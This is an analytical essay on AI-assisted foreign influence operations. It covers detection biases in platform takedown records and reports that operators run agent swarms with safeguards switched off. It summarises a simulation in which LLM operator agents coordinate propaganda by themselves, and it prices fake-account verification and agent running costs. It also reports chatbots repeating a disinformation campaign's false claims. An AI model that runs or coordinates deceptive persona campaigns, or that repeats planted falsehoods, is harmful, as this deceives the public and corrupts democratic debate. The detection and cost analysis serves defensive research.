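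| Expectation | Evidence so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Meta's countries of origin rose from 68 to 81, but it reported fewer networks a year | Undecided |
| Contractors become more important | Firms appear in just under a fifth of Meta's networks before and after 2022 | Not confirmed |
| Larger campaigns | Output grew in most of the cases Graphika reviewed | Correct |
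| New tactics, such as chatbots that argue with individuals | A few cases, including the copied activist | Beginning |
| More persuasive content | Mostly poor work, with exceptions such as Bogus Bylines | Mostly wrong for exposed cases |
| Propaganda becomes harder to find | Exposed cases cannot settle it | Untested |

The rise from 68 countries to 81 weakly supports the first expectation, because a running total can only grow. Growth also slowed after 2022. Meta had found networks from 68 countries in about five years, and it added only 13 more in the next three and a half. But the easiest countries to add came first, and Meta was also publishing less.

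### Why the record can mislead

Takedown records depend on where investigators look. Meta has attributed 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China, although China has thousands of offices that do this work. In *Counter-FIMI*, a review for NATO's center for strategic communications, Colley (2026) notes that research on foreign influence still concentrates on Russia and on Western targets, often depends on the limited data that platforms share, and hardly examines producers other than states. Elections also attract investigators' attention. Meta removed a Russian network with only six Facebook accounts and four Pages before Hungary's 2026 vote, and might well have missed one of that size in a country where nobody was looking for it.

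Large networks are easier to detect because they contain more pairs of accounts that could be linked. Investigators often start from two accounts that share something, such as a device or an internet address. A network of n accounts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 accounts make 45 pairs and 100 accounts make 4,950. If each pair independently has a 0.1 percent chance of showing a visible link, the chance of at least one link is about 4 percent for the network of 10 and over 99 percent for the network of 100. Real links are not independent, since one careless operator can expose a whole network at once, but smaller networks are still harder to detect.

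Operators who run open-weight models, as CopyCop probably has since 2025, leave no record with an AI company. Their accounts still post in public, so these missing records bias the AI companies' takedown data much more than Meta's.

Finally, the companies publish less than they used to. Twitter's archive is gone, and Meta has moved from monthly to semiannual reports. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) covered two quarters and put influence operations between chapters on fraud and on AI. The August 2026 report describes one Social Design Agency network as an example and mentions that Meta removed several other clusters, but doesn't list them. The report's count of 12 is therefore a minimum.

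These biases can hide a large change. Suppose that 20 large producers publish 100,000 posts a year each, and 80 small ones publish 1,000 each. Platforms find and report 60 percent of the large producers and 5 percent of the small ones. After cheap models arrive, the number of small producers rises to 400 and each publishes 10,000 posts, while the large ones don't change. The new posts no longer repeat the same text, and the platforms publish fewer cases, so the chance that a small producer appears in a report falls to 1 percent.

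| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small producers | 80 | 400 |
| Large producers | 20 | 20 |
| Takedowns of small producers | 4 | 4 |
| Takedowns of large producers | 12 | 12 |
| Total takedowns | 16 | 16 |
| Large producers' share of all posts | 96% | 33% |
| Large producers' share of posts in the takedown record | 99.7% | 97% |

The number of producers has more than quadrupled, and the large ones' share of output has fallen from nearly all to a third, yet the takedown record looks almost the same. In general, the number of small producers in takedown reports stays level if their total number grows by the same factor as their chance of being reported shrinks. For example, if there are five times as many small producers, each must be a fifth as likely to appear in a report.

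It is hard to judge whether the detection rate has fallen that much. Meta found its 2026 networks through behavior and technical traces and considers these methods as effective as before, which suggests that varied text alone has not done much to hide them. But the company has an interest in saying so, and it cannot count the networks it missed. On the other hand, its published total fell by more than half in 2022, before good models were available, so changes in reporting alone can be large. A hidden doubling of small producers since 2022 is plausible, but a hidden hundredfold increase is not, because even at a fraction of the old detection rate, some of the extra producers should have turned up in Meta's reports.

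## What autonomous agents would change

In nearly all the operations that companies have taken down, a model produced text or pictures and people did most of the rest. An AI agent is a model that can also operate software and carry out a long task without a person approving each step. If asked to oppose the port lease, a text generator returns a comment, while an agent could open the account, post the comment, argue with whoever replies, compare two versions of the message, and write the ministry's monthly report. Most of these tasks are distribution and management, which make up most of an operation's cost once text costs almost nothing. Agents could therefore reorganize influence work more than further drops in the cost of text would.

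### First reports from the field

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used agents for every stage of an influence campaign. The story, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), relies mostly on unnamed US officials and security researchers. They said the operators took Chinese open-weight models, usually with the safeguards switched off, and deployed hundreds of agents that opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and started posting. They called the campaigns crude, and traced the Iranian and Chinese ones to governments and two Israeli ones to private companies.

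Meta described a smaller role for AI in what looks like the same Iranian network. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed 35 accounts whose operators had made some of their content, including memes, with AI. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) puts the network's Instagram following at about 79,400, consistent with the Times' figure of nearly 80,000. One or two people could run 35 accounts by hand, so the claim that agents did everything depends on the word of the unnamed officials. Meta did write, in general terms, that AI is now part of systems that produce and distribute content with little human help.

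The Times' sources said one of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, used agents to create thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's national election, some for Benjamin Netanyahu and some against him. Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026) reports that IntelEye confirmed using DeepSeek but called the work defensive research and said it runs no influence campaigns. Posting on both sides would be consistent with either a test or an attempt to inflame the argument.

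### The case for worrying about swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. One person could run thousands of personas this way. Detectors catch older bot networks because the accounts behave too much alike, but a swarm's accounts might not.

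Schroeder and colleagues consider false consensus the main danger. People form opinions partly from what others seem to think, and a crowd's combined judgment is only reliable if its members judge independently. Thousands of personas that seem unrelated could make a fringe view look like the majority's. A swarm could also harass critics until they withdraw from public life, or fill the web with text that later models learn from. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and mention trends that might limit them, such as growing public skepticism.

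One of their predictions is that attention may concentrate on celebrities, politicians and big brands. If machine-written posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Cheap agents would then make an established audience more valuable and make it harder for newcomers to get noticed.

The evidence that labor was the main limit on earlier operations is weak. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think the campaign shows how cost and slow experimentation held back operations run by people. But the agency had hundreds of staff and its posts still reached few users, which suggests that distribution was at least as much of a limit as labor.

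They also suggest that swarms might run millions of small experiments and copy whichever message does best. Experiments need readers, though. Suppose one view in 1,000 leads to a like or repost, roughly the rate of the pro-Republican network that Linvill and Warren found on X in 2024, and a better message would double that. To detect the difference with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of success, each version needs n views:

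n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates, 0.001 and 0.002, so n is about 23,500 views per version. At 40 views a post, a test needs nearly 600 posts of each version. The 2024 network posted about 16,000 times a month, enough for about 14 such tests. An account whose posts draw 150,000 views would need only one post of each version, so automated testing mostly helps producers that already have an audience.

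### Defenses, and whom they would hurt

Schroeder and colleagues don't expect to prevent swarms, so they propose defenses that would make them more expensive and easier to find. Platforms would continuously scan for accounts that coordinate in statistically unlikely ways, and outsiders would audit the results. Users could turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts probably written by a swarm. Researchers would release simulated swarms into synthetic networks to test the detectors. An "AI Influence Observatory" of universities, nonprofits and international bodies would pool evidence and publish verified reports. Governments could also deploy labeled agents to answer propaganda. Schroeder and colleagues consider this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent.

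Under other proposals, platforms would pay nothing for content that swarms spread, ignore fake engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Platforms that refused could lose access to app stores and advertising markets. Stronger proof of identity would raise the cost of each account, and some systems could let verified people post anonymously.

Identity checks would probably shift production toward large producers, because a government can supply thousands of real citizens with real documents and a lone operator can't. Testing AI companies' new models for persuasiveness, another proposal, would do little about operators who have already downloaded an open-weight model. Setting up an observatory would also mean reversing recent American policy. DiResta (2026) points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that the United States has dismantled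 much of its capacity for this work, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

### Ten operators among forty users

The best-documented test of whether agents can coordinate by themselves is a simulation led by researchers at the University of Southern California. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned toward the campaign's message and half against it. In each of 50 rounds, every agent saw a feed and could post, comment, reshare or follow.

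The researchers compared three settings and ran each three times. In the simplest, operators knew only the goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most structured, they also proposed strategies every five rounds, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a list of five.

| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Planning sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reshares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
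| Similarity of operators' posts, from 0 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reshares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues stress that giving operators a list of their teammates worked nearly as well as planning sessions, but this is truer of how tightly the operators cooperated than of their effect on others. The list produced only about 60 percent of the extra reshares that planning sessions did, and less than half of the extra hashtag use. Neither the list nor the sessions brought more comments or a more varied audience.

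Even so, ten agents with a list of names reinforced each other without a manager, whereas the Internet Research Agency paid managers to keep its trolls on message. An operation run by such agents would lose much of its middle management, along with the messages between leaders and staff that can leak.

The simulation differs greatly from a real platform. A fifth of its users were operators, while even 200,000 fake accounts would be a tiny fraction of X's users. Nobody removed any accounts. The same model played the campaigners and their audience, so the experiment shows how readily Llama agents go along with other Llama agents. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the university's own summary, reports that the researchers later got consistent results with 500 agents, but it gives no figures. Consistent results in a larger network make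 it less likely that the original finding came from the small group's size, but the other differences from a real platform remain.

The operator agents also became more alike, which would make a swarm easier to detect. Their posts scored around 0.9 for similarity, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary users' posts, and they were about three times as likely as ordinary users to reshare the same posts. Nobody had told the agents to hide, so a careful person running them might get a better result. But agents that coordinate by copying each other's successes will tend to leave this kind of pattern.

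### What stays scarce

Even if agents made labor free, an influence operation would still need accounts that pass platforms' checks. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell one-time use of a number to receive it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracked these prices daily for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. From July 2024 to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.10 on X or Instagram, $0.89 on Telegram and $1.02 on WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The average was $0.26 in the United States, and country averages ranged from $0.08 in Russia to $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

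The table applies three of these prices to networks of different sizes. Half of the networks in Meta's August 2026 report had 35 accounts or fewer, the Turkish firm BBS had about 1,000, and X has removed a network of 200,000, according to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

| Verification | Price each | 35 accounts | 1,000 accounts | 200,000 accounts |
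|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, world average | $0.10 | $3.50 | $100 | $20,000 |
| Telegram, world average | $0.89 | $31 | $890 | $178,000 |
| Japanese number, average of all platforms | $4.93 | $173 | $4,930 | $986,000 |

These prices hardly limit anyone on X, where John Mark Dougan's $3,000 a month would buy 30,000 verifications. The same money would buy only about 600 verifications with Japanese phone numbers, so strict SIM rules could stop a small producer, though a government would just pay. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

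However, the listed price is for one attempt at verification, which may fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's over 90 percent, largely because platforms can recognize virtual numbers more easily than physical SIM cards. If both charged the American average of $0.26, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first provider and $0.29 from the second.

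The cost of accounts per post depends on how long each account survives. If a platform removes a $0.29 account after 20 posts, the account adds about 1.5 cents to the cost of each, three times the price of lightly reviewed text. If it lasts for 1,000 posts, the added cost is negligible. Replacing accounts also takes labor. If each replacement cost $6.84, Musser's estimate for a new account with an AI company, it would add 34 cents to each of 20 posts, and an agent could eliminate most of that. This is the clearest way agents would help a small producer. But platforms can respond by removing accounts sooner, which would again favor whoever owns the most phones. One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a vendor with many customers recovers the card's cost faster than an operator running a single campaign.

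Agents also cost money to run, because they read far more than they write. Suppose each account checks its feed 50 times a day, each time reading 100 posts of 40 tokens and producing 500 tokens of reasoning and text. This costs $19.50 a month per account at Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and about $1 with GPT-6 Luna. Dougan's whole budget would pay for about 150 accounts on Kimi. A small model on a home computer would avoid these fees but could handle fewer accounts.

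Using agents does not in itself attract real readers. Late in 2025, Meta removed about 300 Iran-linked accounts and pages whose operators had tried to build relationships before introducing political messages, which is the slow work that agents are supposed to make cheap. About 41,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram personas, but real users barely engaged with them, according to The Record. Fake engagement is easy to buy. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros paid for 90,000 views or 200 comments on a typical post.

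Influence operations also struggle to gain trust, though AI chatbots may lend them credibility. On October 20, 2026, a probably AI-generated video linked to Russia falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Because a chatbot's answer has no follower count, a false claim it repeats can look equally credible whether it came from a ministry or a lone operator.

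### How spam divided the work

Twenty years ago, email spammers could send messages almost for free. Anyone could join an affiliate program for pills or counterfeit watches, advertise its shops, and earn a commission on each sale. But the many advertisers depended on a few suppliers. In *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*, John, Moshchuk and colleagues (2009) found that six botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, sent 79 percent of the spam reaching the University of Washington. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) bought goods from the advertised shops and traced the payments. Three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

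*PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) analyzed leaked records of pharmacy programs and found that the affiliates were also unequal, with about a tenth of them bringing in most of the revenue. Low entry costs therefore produced many small participants and a few successful ones, with a concentrated group of suppliers serving them. The market for fake accounts could develop in the same way, with SIM vendors in place of the botnets. The supplier in Pakistan that created 575,000 accounts already plays a somewhat similar role.

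The comparison with spam doesn't hold for payment. A spammer's customers had to pay by card, so investigators could press a few banks to close the merchants' accounts. The audience of an influence operation pays nothing, and the sponsor pays the producer out of sight. Spam affiliates also earned money only when somebody bought something, so the people running a program knew which affiliates were effective, while a ministry that sponsors an influence operation often can't tell whether its producers are. Spam is a closer match for the political pages that earn money from views. Meta and YouTube pay the owners of those pages, so they can cut off the income, as the banks could for spam.

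### Three forecasts, with conditions

Influence operations may not become more efficient even if agents make that possible, because sponsors keep paying without knowing what they get. In her October 2026 assessment for Lawfare, DiResta accepts that generative AI can improve both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. A sponsor may be satisfied with less than a change in opinion. Jackson and Hendrix report that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about, and that a new study by the Clemson team traces Storm-1516's stories about Volodymyr Zelensky from social media into Google searches. Search volume is harder for a contractor to inflate than post counts, so sponsors who measured it could choose better between contractors.

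The forecasts run to the end of 2028 and include signs that outsiders could check. More than one forecast could come true, since they concern different levels of the work.

Large state bureaucracies will persist where governments protect them, pay them from general budgets, and judge them by how much they produce. Police units also have powers that no agent can replace. Iran has used AI heavily during its war with the United States and Israel, but Recorded Future (2026) concluded that AI had improved its tactics without changing its basic strategy. Both of the false-front operations that OpenAI exposed used ChatGPT for internal reporting, so some of the new capacity is going to internal administration. A new leak or sanctions list would support this forecast if it showed that the Social Design Agency or a Chinese police unit had kept at least three quarters of its staff while publishing several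 times as much. The forecast would be wrong if staff fell by half and output held steady.

If platforms remove new accounts quickly and demand better identification, a few suppliers will serve many clients, because old accounts, physical phones and working software would be worth renting, as botnets were. GoLaxy advertised something similar, though nobody has shown that clients used it. Investigators would then see the same devices or software behind campaigns for unrelated sponsors, and one takedown would stop at least five such campaigns.

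Many small independent producers will appear only if a longer list of conditions is met: cheap accounts survive for months, agents run well on home computers, feeds show people posts from accounts they don't follow, and enough people have a reason to run an operation. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, the operator in Bangladesh was the only one of nine with no sign of a sponsor or client. This forecast would look right if a third of the cases in a later report of similar size also showed no such sign, and if independent searches of one platform kept finding different networks.

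The safest of these predictions is that bureaucracies will persist, because that mostly requires governments to carry on as they are. Shared suppliers seem more likely than many independent producers, since nearly every defense platforms might adopt makes an account more expensive to maintain. That would change if platforms largely stopped removing fake accounts, which some might prefer because fake users make their audience look bigger.
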